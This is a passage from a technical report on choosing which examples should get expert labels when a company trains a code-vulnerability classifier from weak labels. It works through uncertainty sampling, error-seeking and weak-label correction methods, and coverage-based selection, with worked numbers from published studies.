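1. A label on an item with predicted probability *p* carries information about the boundary in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99, so one label on a toss-up is worth about 25 labels on near-certain items.
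2. Uncertainty sampling collects labels worth about 0.25 each. Random sampling collects labels worth the pool's average of *p*(1 − *p*).
3. If the model is calibrated, its chance of being wrong on an item, *e*, is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Then *p*(1 − *p*) equals *e*(1 − *e*), which lies between *e*/2 and *e*. The pool's average therefore lies between half the error rate and the full error rate, Err.
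4. Dividing 0.25 by those limits gives 1/(4 Err) < data efficiency < 1/(2 Err).

In label terms, the saving is between 1 − 4 Err and 1 − 2 Err.

| Lowest achievable error | Data efficiency | Labels needed to match 300 random ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5 to 25 | 12 to 24 |
| 5% | 5 to 10 | 30 to 60 |
| 10% | 2.5 to 5 | 60 to 120 |
| 20% | 1.25 to 2.5 | 120 to 240 |
| 30% | 1 to 1.7 | 180 to 300 |

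The formula applies to very large samples and leaves out the labels on randomly chosen examples that are needed to find the boundary, so 12 labels are unlikely to replace 300 in practice. It also assumes that the other features vary in much the same way near the boundary as elsewhere.

Mussmann and Liang tested the idea on 21 yes/no datasets from OpenML, each with at least 10,000 examples and fewer than 100 features. They started by labelling 100 random examples, then added uncertain ones until they had 1,000. Data efficiency had a correlation of 0.79 with the inverse of the error, and it was at least 3 on datasets with an error below 10%.

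They also cite Geifman and El-Yaniv's image experiments with neural networks. Data efficiency was 6 on handwritten digits (1% error), 2 on a ten-class photo dataset (10% error) and 1 on a hundred-class one (35% error). The order fits the theory, but the formula predicts 25 to 50 for the digits, so the results fell furthest short where the predicted savings were largest. Mallen and Belrose's models reached about 13% error at the largest budget. The formula predicts a data efficiency of roughly 2 to 4 at that error rate, but selection gave only a small gain. The formula is better for ranking tasks than for forecasting how many labels a project will save.

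Examples near 50% are valuable in logistic regression because the probability rises smoothly from one side of the boundary to the other, so their labels show where the boundary runs and improve predictions on both sides. Ambiguous examples can be worthless when there is no boundary to find, as in a cluster of look-alike functions where the probability stays at 50% throughout.

Suppose the company builds one detector for passwords written directly into code, with an achievable error of 3%, and another for flaws that depend on a function's callers, with an achievable error of 25%. If each would need 300 labels on randomly chosen examples, the formula suggests 18 to 36 labels on selected examples for the password detector and 150 to 300 for the other. Ranking both pools together by uncertainty would send most of the labels to the caller-dependent flaws, where selection helps least. *Improving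 Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) criticises a method by Kung and colleagues for a similar reason: it labels the most uncertain tasks first, so it would use its whole budget on the hardest ones. The company should set a separate budget for each task and then select examples within that task.

Selecting examples can save many labels but improve accuracy only slightly at a fixed budget. In this theory, the error above the achievable minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of labels. If 300 random labels leave a classifier one percentage point above its minimum error, selection with a data efficiency of 5 would match that with 60 labels, a saving of 80%. Using all 300 labels on selected examples would leave the classifier 0.2 points above the minimum, a gain of 0.8 points.

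Mussmann and Liang suggest running a small pilot to estimate the final error, then using uncertainty sampling if that estimate is below about 10%. Alternatively, a team can label examples at random until the test error falls below 10% and then switch to uncertainty sampling.

### How strongly to favour uncertain examples

Their theory assumes that the scoring model's boundary is roughly right. *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) studies the case where a separate and possibly poor model, the *surrogate*, scores the examples.

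1. Start with *N* unlabelled examples and a surrogate that predicts their labels better than chance.
2. Use its predictions to give each example a selection probability, scaled so that about *n* examples are selected.
3. Buy labels for those examples and train a new model on them.

The surrogate resembles the company's weak supervisor, but the study doesn't train on the surrogate's labels and discards the unselected examples. It therefore tests the selection rule, not the combination of weak and gold labels.

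Its main family of rules selects an example with probability

π = min(*c* · [*p*(1 − *p*)]^α, 1)

where *p* is the surrogate's probability for one of the two labels and *c* sets the total number selected. When α is 0, selection is random. Positive values favour uncertain, or "hard", examples and negative values favour "easy" ones. With α = 0.5, an example at *p* = 0.5 is five times as likely to be selected as one at 0.99. With α = 2 it is more than 600 times as likely. As α grows without limit, the rule simply takes the *n* most uncertain examples.

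Kolossov and colleagues compared two ways of training on the selected set. *Unbiased* training weights each example by 1/π, where π is its probability of being selected, so that the weighted set represents the full pool on average. The other method weights all selected examples equally.

Unbiased training can undo the benefit of selection. Suppose we want to estimate the slope of a straight line through noisy points, with *x* spread evenly between −1 and 1. Points near the ends give a much more precise estimate of the slope than points near zero. If randomly selecting a tiny share of the pool gives an error of 1, the best unbiased scheme gives 0.75, while selecting only the points closest to the ends and weighting them equally gives 0.33. The unbiased scheme also selects more points near the ends, but it gives each of them less weight. When extreme points are rare, its error can be more than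 30 times that of the equal-weight scheme, and Kolossov and colleagues prove that this ratio has no upper limit.

Equal weights are safe in this example because the true relationship is a straight line, so the end points follow the same line as the rest. If the relationship were curved, a line fitted to the ends could miss the middle.

A test on real data used photographs from car journeys to train logistic regression to detect whether a picture contained a car. The pool contained 34,345 images, each reduced to 2,048 numbers by a pretrained network. The smallest surrogate was trained on about 1,470 other labelled images.

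Models trained on selected images beat a model trained on the whole pool until the selected share fell to about 40%, or 13,700 images. The surrogate's 1,470 extra training labels do not explain this, since they bring the total at that share to less than half of the 34,345 in the whole pool. According to the theory, dropping data can help only if the model's form is wrong, as when logistic regression assumes that a straight line separates the classes and it does not. Some examples then add more noise than information, and a model can do better without them.

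Below a share of 30%, results depended heavily on how strongly the rule favoured hard examples. With equal weights, the mild rule (α = 0.5) did substantially better than α = 2 or taking the most uncertain images. Choosing easy examples did worse than random selection at every share. The company's 180 labels cover 1.8% of its pool, well within the range where taking only the most uncertain items is risky.

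A better surrogate did not produce a better selection. With the full pool, training the surrogate on ten times as much data hardly changed test error. With a pool a tenth of the size, the weakest surrogate gave the best results. If that holds for language models, the company need not keep its experts waiting while it perfects the surrogate. But the experiments used a linear classifier trained on fixed image features, whereas fine-tuning a language model also changes its features.

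### When easy examples are the better choice

When labels are scarce compared with the number of features, favouring easy examples can work better than favouring hard ones. Kolossov and colleagues found that it generally did in simulations with 6,870 examples and 3,000 features. With so few examples, many different boundaries fit the data, and an example deep inside one class shows more clearly which direction separates the classes. Examples near the boundary differ mostly in ways unrelated to their class.

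*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) proves sharper versions of both results for linear models. When there are far more examples than features, and both the labels and the measure of difficulty are perfect, the best plan for a model trained with squared error is to keep only the hardest examples, exactly two for each feature. With few examples, keeping the easiest ones is best, provided the measure of difficulty is excellent. When that measure was noticeably inaccurate, discarding any examples made the model worse.

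The best choice also depends on label quality. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) shows that when data are plentiful and the measure of difficulty is excellent, a learner should keep hard examples if their labels are accurate and easy ones if their labels are poor. The company has both kinds of label, so the result suggests buying gold labels for uncertain items and using weak labels for clear ones. The theory covers only one set of labels at a time, so this combination remains untested.

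Dohmatob and colleagues connect their theory to language models through published results on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 selected problems gave 56.7% accuracy on the 2024 questions, while using all 59,000 problems in the pool gave 53.3%. The 2024 competition had 30 questions, so the gap is one question. The comparison also lacks a baseline of 1,000 randomly chosen problems. More data did help on the hardest questions, where accuracy rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 52.1% with 10,000. Their explanation is that the model was already strong on most questions and needed only refinement, but was weak on the hardest ones.

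Nobody knows how many features effectively matter when a company fine-tunes a large language model with 180 gold labels. If training on weak labels has already taught the model most of the task, the number may be small, and labelling the examples it is unsure about should work better than labelling random ones. But if the strong model is still near chance, its uncertainty scores mean little, and the company is better off labelling randomly chosen examples.

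### Confident errors

Uncertainty sampling cannot find mistakes that the model makes with confidence. Suppose the strong model gets 1,400 of the 10,000 items wrong after weak training, and 1,000 of those errors are test functions that it rates 95% likely to be vulnerable. The 180 items closest to 0.5 would include none of these functions. Retraining on those 180 could leave the mistaken pattern in place, and the next round of selection would then miss the same functions.

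The theory behind large label savings excludes this case by assuming a calibrated model, an assumption that does not always hold on real data. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) trained models to predict the formation energy of chemical compounds, leaving out every compound that contained fluorine, and tested whether uncertainty could guide the choice of new samples. No uncertainty score in the study, recalibrated or not, beat random sampling on the fluorine compounds, which differed strongly from the training data. Committees of models, which measure uncertainty by disagreement, did no better. Recalibration relies on data with known answers, so it may not correct a model's confidence about kinds of examples missing from those data.

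A simple remedy is to choose some of the examples at random. Mussmann and Liang's theoretical version of uncertainty sampling does this with a fixed probability, although they added it for a technical reason, to make sure the labelled examples cover every direction in the data. If the company chose 36 of its 180 examples at random and 10% of the pool were confident errors, it would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. It would expect to find only three or four, which may be enough for a person to see a pattern but too few to retrain a model.

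Another option is to avoid the most uncertain items. *Sample-efficient end-to-end Optical Music Recognition through Active Learning* (2026), which trains models to read sheet music, tests rules that pick items near the average uncertainty or near its quartiles, alongside a rule that picks the most uncertain items. The average and quartile rules avoid spending the budget on unreadable items, but they are still unlikely to pick an item the model is 99% sure about.

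Kolossov and colleagues propose allowing for error in the surrogate by using the most uncertain probabilities that are still plausible. Suppose two equally common kinds of function have surrogate probabilities of 0.40 and 0.02. With α = 0.5, the rule selects the second kind 29% as often as the first. If the surrogate could be off by 0.1, the rule treats the probabilities as 0.50 and 0.12, and selects the second kind 65% as often as the first. The company has to guess the size of the surrogate's error, and an allowance of 0.1 would not be enough for test code to which the model assigns a probability of 0.95 when the true probability is near 0.

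The company can also check for confident errors before it spends any of the 180 labels. It already has 120 random gold labels, 60 for validation and 60 from its trial, and the weakly trained model has seen none of them. If confident errors make up 10% of the pool, about 12 should appear among those 120. The company should list every item on which the model was more than 90% sure and wrong, and check whether they have something in common. If most are test functions, it can send more test functions to its experts, whatever their uncertainty scores. If it finds no confident errors, uncertainty sampling would be much safer, though the pool could still contain up to about 250 of them (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

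## Selecting examples whose weak label is probably wrong

Uncertainty sampling uses only the model's probabilities. The company also has a weak label for every item and can compare it with the model's prediction. If the weak label is "vulnerable" and the strong model predicts "safe", exactly one of them is wrong, because the task has only two possible answers. An error-seeking rule sends items like this to the experts.

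### Counting the disagreements

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 weak labels in the pool are wrong. After training on the weak labels, the strong model disagrees with them on 1,500 items, and the weak label is wrong on 1,000 of these. The model therefore repeats the other 1,000 wrong labels.

| | Weak label right | Weak label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the weak label | 7,500 | 1,000 |
| Model disagrees with the weak label | 500 | 1,000 |

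If the experts checked 300 of the disagreements, they would find about 200 wrong weak labels, compared with about 60 in 300 items drawn at random from the whole pool. With the 180 gold labels the company has left, they would find about 120 instead of 36. But checking disagreements would not find any of the 1,000 errors that the model shares with the weak supervisor.

The company can estimate these counts from its 120 random gold labels before it uses any of the other 180. About 18 of those 120 items should be disagreements, and the weak label should be wrong on about 12 of the 18. An error rate estimated from 18 items is rough (67%, give or take 22 points), but it can show whether the rate among disagreements is well above the pool's 20%.

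### Keeping the model from memorising weak labels

The comparison works poorly if the model has memorised the weak labels. A large network can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones, and its predictions then match them.

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, measured how often image classifiers reproduce the wrong labels they were trained on. They trained the classifiers on 10,000 photographs, 15% of them wrongly labelled, and checked the predictions for the same photographs. An ordinary network reproduced 45.5% of the wrong labels. A linear classifier reproduced only 12.6% when it used features that a network had learned from the images without any labels. At those rates, the linear classifier would disagree with about 1,310 of the 1,500 wrong labels and the ordinary network with about 820. Only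 about half of either model's disagreements were real errors, so memorisation made the ordinary network miss more errors but did not make its disagreements less reliable.

To avoid it, the company can split the pool into five parts, train on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its weak label. This takes five training runs. Stopping a single run early and using its predictions from that point takes less compute. Networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they learn the exceptions, so early in training a wrong label usually conflicts with the model's prediction. Bernhardt and colleagues also tested co-teaching, which relies on this tendency and trains two networks side by side, each choosing the images that the other learns from. The pair reproduced 26.8% of the wrong labels.

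Neither precaution works against consistent mistakes, because a model can learn their pattern from four fifths of the data and may learn it early in training.

### Choosing among the disagreements

The company can afford to check only 180 of its 1,500 disagreements. A natural choice is to start with the weak labels that the model considers least likely. Bernhardt and colleagues rank items by

score = −log *p*(weak label) − *H*(*p*)

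where *p* is the model's prediction and *H* is its entropy. The first term is large when the model gives the weak label a low probability. The second lowers the rank of ambiguous items, because in their procedure annotators label an item repeatedly until one answer has a majority, and ambiguous items use up more of the budget.

Suppose a model sorts functions into "buffer overflow", "memory leak" and "no flaw". Two functions have the weak label "no flaw", and the model gives that label a 5% chance for each. If the model gives "buffer overflow" 94% for the first function, the score is 3.00 − 0.25 = 2.75. If it splits the remaining probability almost evenly between the two flaws for the second function, the score is 3.00 − 0.86 = 2.14. The weak label is equally doubtful in both cases, but the experts should be able to label the first function faster.

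With only two labels, the entropy term makes no practical difference. If *r* is the model's probability that the weak label is wrong, the score simplifies to *r* log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), which increases with *r* whenever *r* is above about 0.22. When the model disagrees with the weak label, *r* is always above 0.5, so the company can sort these examples by *r* alone and get the same order. Bernhardt and colleagues found that the entropy term had little effect on their yes/no chest X-ray task and suspected that the two-label format was the reason, which the algebra supports.

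Their simulations started with about 13% wrong labels on the X-rays and 15% on the photographs. To reach 90% correct labels, selection using a score based on an ordinary network needed a third as many new annotations as random selection on the X-rays, and two fifths as many on the photographs. In another test, 40% of the labels in a set of 50,000 photographs were wrong, and a selection model trained on other photographs picked 10% of the set for checking. Of those picks, 97.5% had wrong labels when the errors were random, and 86.8% did when the errors depended on what the image showed. Ranked picks can therefore contain a much higher share of wrong labels than the two thirds that the company would get from an unranked draw of its disagreements.

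The threefold saving applies to the correctness of the dataset, not the accuracy of a model trained on it. For model accuracy, Bernhardt and colleagues compared selection methods with one another but not with random selection. They used 5,000 photographs, 30% of them wrongly labelled, and relabelled about a third of the set. An ordinary network's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.4% when an ordinary network chose the images to relabel, and to 70.9% when the model with features learned without labels chose them. Training on entirely correct labels gave 73.6%. The better error detector therefore added 2.5 points, but the budget covered about a third of the data, while the company's covers 1.8%.

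The ranking can also fail if errors are too common. Bernhardt and colleagues expect it to degrade towards random selection as wrong labels begin to outnumber correct ones within some classes, because the model then learns the wrong label as the normal one.

### Errors that both models share

In the running example, the weak label is wrong on 1,000 (11.8%) of the 8,500 items where the model agrees with it. If the company gold-labelled 36 random items from that group, it would find about four of these errors. Checking the weak labels against a second model that was not trained on them might find the errors with fewer gold labels, since that model has not learned the weak supervisor's systematic errors.

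In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a procedure that uses two models. The first, a language model that also accepts images, labels every item. The second, the critic, sees the item and its label and estimates the probability that the label is wrong. People then review the items with the highest estimates. The critic needs no training and can be a commercial model that returns only text.

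Using different models as annotator and critic usually gave the best results, although self-criticism was close behind on most datasets. Lin and colleagues note other research in which models favoured their own answers. Asking the critic to reason step by step before giving a probability usually helped, but the same instruction did not consistently help annotators. Models that labelled well also tended to criticise well, so Lin and colleagues recommend testing the available models on a small human-labelled set, then using the best as annotator and the second best as critic. The company could use its 120 random gold labels for that test.

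They then trained smaller models on the partly corrected labels. The table shows test accuracy on three of the six datasets for the setup that selected items for review by a threshold on the critic's estimate and used a training loss adapted to the mixture of labels. GPT-4o was both annotator and critic.

| Dataset | Machine labels only | With human review | Human labels only | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
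| Photographs in ten classes | 81.6% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 11.5% |
| Car models | 83.7% | 86.0% | 87.9% | 9.6% |
| Irony in tweets | 60.7% | 68.2% | 70.2% | 33.8% |

Lin and colleagues describe this as a saving of up to 90% in human cost, but the comparison is with labelling everything by hand, not with random selection. They also set the number of reviews equal to the annotator's true number of errors, which a company would not know. Still, the critic probably helped a good deal, because reviewing a random 11.5% of GPT-4o's labels on the photographs would have raised their accuracy only from 88.5% to 89.8%. The adapted loss also helped, since ordinary training on the same partly corrected photographs gave 85.6%.

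Another method selected each item for review with a probability proportional to its estimated error, then weighted the reviewed items by the inverse of that probability. It failed badly on the car dataset, with 11.5% accuracy. With a small budget, the selection probabilities were close to zero, so a few items received enormous weights.

The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones should find more errors. But a critic may have learned the same misconceptions about secure code as the weak supervisor. The company can check this on the roughly 12 shared errors it should find among its 120 random gold labels. If the critic gives most of them high error estimates, the critic is worth running on the whole pool.

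### Correcting a whole group at once

Those 12 shared errors may also have something in common, such as all being test functions. One gold label could then give information about many other items. *Active WeaSuL* (Biegel, El-Khatib and colleagues, 2021) presents a method based on this idea.

The weak supervisor is a set of rules written by experts. For code functions, the rules might be "a security fix touched it", "a code analyser flagged it" and "it copies memory without checking a length". Each rule votes on every item, and a statistical model combines the votes into a probability. Items with the same combination of votes form a *bucket* and receive the same probability, so three yes/no rules produce at most eight buckets.

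Without gold labels, the model has to infer how reliable each rule is from how the votes vary together. Biegel and colleagues add a penalty so that gold labels can correct this inference. The model chooses its parameters *z* to minimise

original loss(*z*) + α Σ (*f*(*z*, λᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the gold-labelled items, λᵢ is the set of votes on item *i*, *f* is the resulting probability that the item is positive, and *y*ᵢ is the gold label, 0 or 1. The constant α sets how much the gold labels count. If the model gives 0.8 to an item whose gold label is 0, that item adds 0.64α to the loss. To reduce the loss, the model has to change how it combines the rules, which changes the probabilities of items that no expert has seen.

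An earlier method by Nashaat and colleagues (2019) corrects the rules' votes only on the labelled item. If the rules vote 1, 1, 0 and the gold label is 1, it changes the third vote to 1. Biegel and colleagues point out that this slightly increases the weight the model gives to the third rule, which was wrong, because it now appears to agree with the others. Their penalty reduces that rule's influence.

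To choose the next item, their maxKL rule compares two estimates for each bucket. One is the model's probability *p*. The other is *q*, the share of positive gold labels collected in that bucket so far. The rule measures the gap between them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

and draws a random item from the bucket with the largest value. Suppose the model gives one bucket a 70% chance of being vulnerable, but only one of its four gold labels is positive. Its divergence is 0.45. Another bucket, with a 90% chance and three positive labels out of four, has a divergence of 0.07, so the next gold label goes to the first bucket.

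If a bucket has no gold labels yet, the rule sets *q* to the model's initial probability, rounded to 0 or 1 and then moved very slightly away from that value. This makes the divergence large when *p* is near 0.5, so the rule tends to select such buckets early.

Biegel and colleagues tested Active WeaSuL on 794 training images, where the task was to decide whether one object was sitting on another. They measured F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the positive items and raises few false alarms. Active WeaSuL reached an F1 of 0.58 after 7 gold labels. Active learning without the rules needed 66 labels to reach that score, and the method of Nashaat and colleagues needed 77. On 1,586 YouTube comments, some of them spam, Active WeaSuL reached 0.85 after 4 labels, while the other two needed 27 and 50.

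These differences are much larger than the effect of selection alone. Plain active learning started without the knowledge in the rules, and Nashaat and colleagues' method used its gold labels differently. To isolate selection, Biegel and colleagues kept the penalty and changed only how items were chosen. On the image task, maxKL did better than both random selection and choosing items with a probability near 0.5, which kept returning to the same evenly split bucket. They show this comparison only as curves. The study also lacks a baseline that gives every item an equal chance, because its random selection drew a bucket at random and then an item from it, so an item in a small bucket was more likely to be chosen than one in a large bucket.

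On the image task, Active WeaSuL reached 0.62 after 16 labels, but plain active learning eventually overtook it. Biegel and colleagues recommend their method for budgets of up to about 60 labels for this task. Plain active learning approached its best performance at around 150. They argue that the rules constrain the model too much once there are enough gold labels to learn without them. On the spam task, plain active learning did not overtake Active WeaSuL within the 100 labels tested. The test sets had only 185 images and 250 comments, so small differences between the curves mean little.

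The company could use the same idea with its single weak supervisor. It could sort functions into eight buckets by their weak label, whether a code analyser raised an alarm, and whether they are test code, and give each bucket about 22 of the 180 gold labels. If 18 of 22 test functions with the weak label "vulnerable" turned out to be safe, the company would have good reason to distrust that label on every test function, including those where the strong model agreed with it.

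### When a classifier can predict the errors

Buckets work only if somebody has thought of the right groups. The company could instead train a *difference classifier* to predict which examples have different weak and gold labels. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) works out when this reduces the number of gold labels needed.

Zhang and Chaudhuri start from a form of active learning that tracks every classifier still consistent with the evidence. If all of these classifiers give an item the same label, the algorithm uses that label. If they disagree, an expert labels the item. Zhang and Chaudhuri change only what happens when the classifiers disagree. The expert then labels the item only if the difference classifier predicts that the weak label is wrong. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the weak label.

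A difference classifier wastes a gold label when it flags a correct weak label. When it misses a wrong one, an error enters the training data, and enough of these errors can keep the final model from ever reaching the best possible accuracy. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore cap the rate of missed errors and, within that limit, make the classifier flag as few items as possible. They also train it only on items in the region of doubt, since the algorithm does not use weak labels anywhere else. If that region covers a tenth of the pool, the difference classifier needs about a tenth as many gold labels.

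The method assumes that the chosen family of difference classifiers contains one that misses few errors. This is enough to guarantee an accurate final model but not to save labels, because a classifier that flags every item satisfies the assumption. To save labels, the family must contain a classifier that misses few errors and also leaves much of the region unflagged.

Let ν be the lowest error that any classifier of the chosen type can reach, and ε the extra error that the company will accept. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of gold labels is at most

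*A* · *d* · (ν²/ε² + 1) + θ · *d*′ · (ν/ε + 1)

*d* and *d*′ measure how flexible the main classifier and the difference classifier are, and θ depends on how quickly the region of doubt shrinks during learning. *A* falls as the difference classifier flags less of that region. Without weak labels, the formula is θ · *d* · (ν²/ε² + 1).

Suppose ν is 10%, ε is 1%, and both classifiers are equally flexible. The first bracket is then 101 and the second is 11. If flagging only part of the region makes *A* half of θ, the total falls from 101 units to 61.5, a saving of 39%. If the difference classifier has to flag everything, *A* is about equal to θ, and training it adds about 11% to the total. So trying a difference classifier adds little labelling when the best achievable error is well above the margin the company will accept. When ν is zero, both brackets equal 1, and learning where the labels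 differ takes about as much labelling as learning the task.

The formula shows which factors matter, but it cannot be used to plan a budget of 300 labels because it omits very large constants. When the region of doubt covers 10% of the pool and ε is 1%, the algorithm as written trains its difference classifier on more than 650,000 examples.

The method also saves few gold labels with two kinds of weak supervisor. If the supervisor is wrong mainly near the boundary between the classes, the savings disappear in the later rounds, because the region of doubt has shrunk to the items near that boundary. Zhang and Chaudhuri suggest switching to plain active learning at that point. If the supervisor's mistakes are random, no classifier can predict them, so catching most of them requires flagging nearly every item.

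In *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022) removed the need for a difference classifier. They therefore did not have to assume that a family known in advance contains a good one, an assumption they call realizability. Their algorithm, WL-AC, measures how often the weak labels are wrong in the region of doubt and uses gold labels to correct for those errors.

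Suppose a candidate classifier disagrees with 250 of 1,000 weak labels, and experts label a random 100 of those 1,000 items. On these 100, the classifier disagrees with 25 weak labels but only 18 gold ones. The weak labels overstated its errors by 7 in 100, or about 70 in 1,000, so the corrected estimate is 180 errors. The more accurate the weak labels, the smaller this correction, and the fewer gold labels are needed to estimate it. In the ideal case, if 20% of the weak labels in the region are wrong, the algorithm can use a fifth as many gold labels as it would without weak labels, plus those it uses to measure that 20%.

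The savings depend on how evenly the weak errors are spread. Chen and colleagues measure this with κ, the highest error rate for any item in the region divided by the lowest. If every item has a 20% chance of a wrong weak label, κ is 1 and the saving can be large. If the rate is 80% for test functions and 5% for others, κ is 16 and the theory doesn't guarantee any saving. A simple difference classifier would work well in that case because it only has to recognise test code, while WL-AC is better suited to scattered errors.

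The algorithm also stops using the weak labels if they are too inaccurate. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of gold labels never grows faster than it would without any weak labels.

A simplified version of WL-AC needed about 40% as many gold labels as random selection and 56% as many as uncertainty sampling in a test on distorted images of handwritten digits. The weak labels came from networks trained on other kinds of distortion. Neither comparison method used these weak labels, so the reduction combines the benefit of having them with the benefit of selection. The networks had two convolutional layers, so they were much smaller than a language model.

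### Error predictors trained on other datasets

A company with 120 random gold labels has about 24 examples of wrong weak labels, which is very few for training a difference classifier. Two more recent methods avoid this shortage by training on existing datasets with known answers.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains a classifier on school science questions from the public benchmark ARC to predict whether the strong model can answer a question. On a new task, the 14-billion-parameter strong model trains on its own answer only if the classifier predicts a chance above 80% that it can answer the question. For the remaining questions, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

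The classifier transfers better to some tasks than to others. On another set of science questions, 89% of the time it ranked a question the model would get right above one the model would get wrong. This was close to the 92% it reached when trained on that set. On school mathematics problems it reached 48%, no better than guessing. With the stronger of two weak supervisors, removing the classifier lowered final accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points across three benchmarks.

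The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, which use the weak supervisor's internal activations, selected weak labels for training better than the supervisor's confidence did. Averaged over five world-knowledge benchmarks, a student model with 7 billion parameters reached 69.3% when trained on randomly chosen weak labels and 69.2% when trained on those the supervisor was most confident about. Adding five worked examples to the supervisor's prompt before measuring confidence raised the confidence-based result to 72.0%. Training on labels selected by the trust function gave 73.7%, and training on correct labels gave 73.8%.

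The company could use the functions that Zhang and Chen re-examined in VulValidate as examples with known answers. It would run its weak supervisor on them and use the supervisor's activations to train a predictor of its mistakes. The supervisor would have to be a language model, since a simple rule has no activations.

Both methods use their scores to decide which weak labels to train on, not which examples should get gold labels. The same scores could also select examples for experts to label, starting with those whose weak labels have the lowest predicted chance of being correct. Lin and colleagues describe a similar earlier system, CDI (Gligorić and colleagues, 2025), which trains a predictor of a language model's annotation errors and uses it to direct human review. CDI is designed to draw reliable conclusions from annotated data, so success at that would not show that choosing examples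 this way trains a better model.

Selecting examples by trust score could also go wrong on hard tasks. One of Uzunoğlu and colleagues' supervisors got fewer than 5% of the hardest competition mathematics problems right, so nearly all its labels on them were wrong. With such a supervisor, the budget would go to the hardest problems, whether or not the strong model could learn anything from them.

### Why finding the most errors may not help the model most

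Bernhardt and colleagues compared their score with BALD, which picks items on which several versions of a model disagree. With the same budget, BALD corrected far fewer labels, but networks trained on the two resulting datasets were almost equally accurate, at 68.4% with their score and 68.3% with BALD.

In the running example, a likely reason is that the weak label can be wrong where the strong model is right. The model is wrong on the 500 items where it disagrees with a correct weak label and on the 1,000 where it repeats a wrong one. If 180 disagreements received gold labels, the model would be right on about 120 of them and wrong on only 60. That is still better than random selection, which would find about 27 of the model's errors. But uncertainty sampling could find up to 90 if the model's probabilities are accurate, because the model would then be wrong on nearly half of the items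 with probabilities close to 0.5.

Ranking the disagreements makes this worse. When the model is 99% sure that a weak label is wrong, the gold label will almost certainly confirm this, so the model will learn very little from it. The company could fix these labels without any expert by replacing them with the model's own predictions, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* does. Doing this for all 1,500 disagreements would correct 1,000 labels and make 500 correct labels wrong, raising the share of correct labels from 80% to 85%. Having experts check the 180 most suspicious items would raise it by at most 1.8 points. The replaced labels would give the model no new information, but neither would most of the gold labels on items it was already sure about.

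Gold labels that confirm the weak label also have some value. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, second-stage training worked best when about half of the gold labels contradicted the weak ones. Here, gold labels would contradict the weak ones on two thirds of the disagreements but only a fifth of randomly chosen items. The company could get close to half by choosing 116 of its 180 items from the disagreements and 64 at random from the pool. The random items would also include about six of the shared errors. Nobody has tested this mixture on a large language model, so the company should compare it with 180 random gold labels before relying on it.

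An error-seeking rule can also leave out whole parts of the pool. Suppose the weak supervisor's most visible mistake is to mark safe functions as vulnerable, so all 1,500 disagreements have the weak label "vulnerable". About 120 of the 180 gold labels would then be "safe", and none would go to a function that the supervisor had marked safe. A model trained on these gold labels last might learn to call doubtful functions safe. If the supervisor had also missed a type of vulnerability, and the strong model had learned to miss it too, the trusted set would contain no examples of that type.

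## Selecting examples that cover the data

Uncertainty sampling and error-seeking rules can leave whole types of function without a gold label. Coverage rules guard against this by spreading the gold labels over the whole pool. Their basic versions use only a measure of how similar two items are, without the weak labels or a model's predictions.

### Measuring similarity

A language model converts each text it reads into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each text is a point in space, and texts that the model processes in similar ways lie close together. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) uses the numbers from the model's last layer at the end of the text. The company could do the same by running the strong model once on each of its 10,000 functions.

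A gold label is useful for predicting the labels of nearby items only if they have the same true label. The function with the 64-byte buffer becomes safe when a programmer adds a length check, but the two versions are nearly identical and may lie very close together. Predicting one version's label from the other's would then give the wrong answer. *Purity* is the share of items whose nearest gold-labelled item has the same true label. The company can estimate it from its 120 random gold labels by comparing each item's label with that of its nearest neighbour among the other 119.

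Purity may improve if the representation comes from a model already trained on the weak labels, because that training moves apart the representations of functions the model has learned to distinguish. *Diversity-Based Active Learning* (2026) compared spreading gold labels across the data's original features with spreading them across a model's predicted probabilities. Using the probabilities gave substantially better results on nearly all datasets. The exception was one where the model was barely better than chance, so its probabilities were mostly noise. In a yes/no task the probability is a single number, so the company would do better to use the full representation from the model trained on weak labels.

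The best-known coverage rule, core-set selection (Sener and Savarese, 2018), minimises the *covering radius*, the largest distance between any item and its nearest gold-labelled item. Because the radius depends only on the worst-covered item, a few strange functions, such as machine-generated ones, can use up much of the budget. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, tested the rule on simulated data and two sets of handwritten digits. The rule is meant to reduce the gap between the model's loss on the pool and its loss on the labelled sample, but a smaller radius did not consistently go with a smaller gap. On the digits, minimising the average distance gave higher purity and accuracy than random sampling.

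Equilbey also shows that the mathematical guarantee behind core-set selection is very weak. Even an improved version is uninformative until the radius is so small that giving each item in the pool the label of its nearest gold item would already label the whole pool correctly.

### TypiClust, ProbCover and MaxHerding

*Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) introduced TypiClust, a three-step method for selecting items that are typical of their part of the pool.

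1. Compute a representation of every item with a model that needed no labels to learn it.
2. Group the items into as many clusters as there will be gold labels in total, counting those already bought. With *B* new labels to buy, at least *B* clusters then contain no gold label.
3. Take the *B* largest of these clusters and buy a gold label for the most typical item in each.

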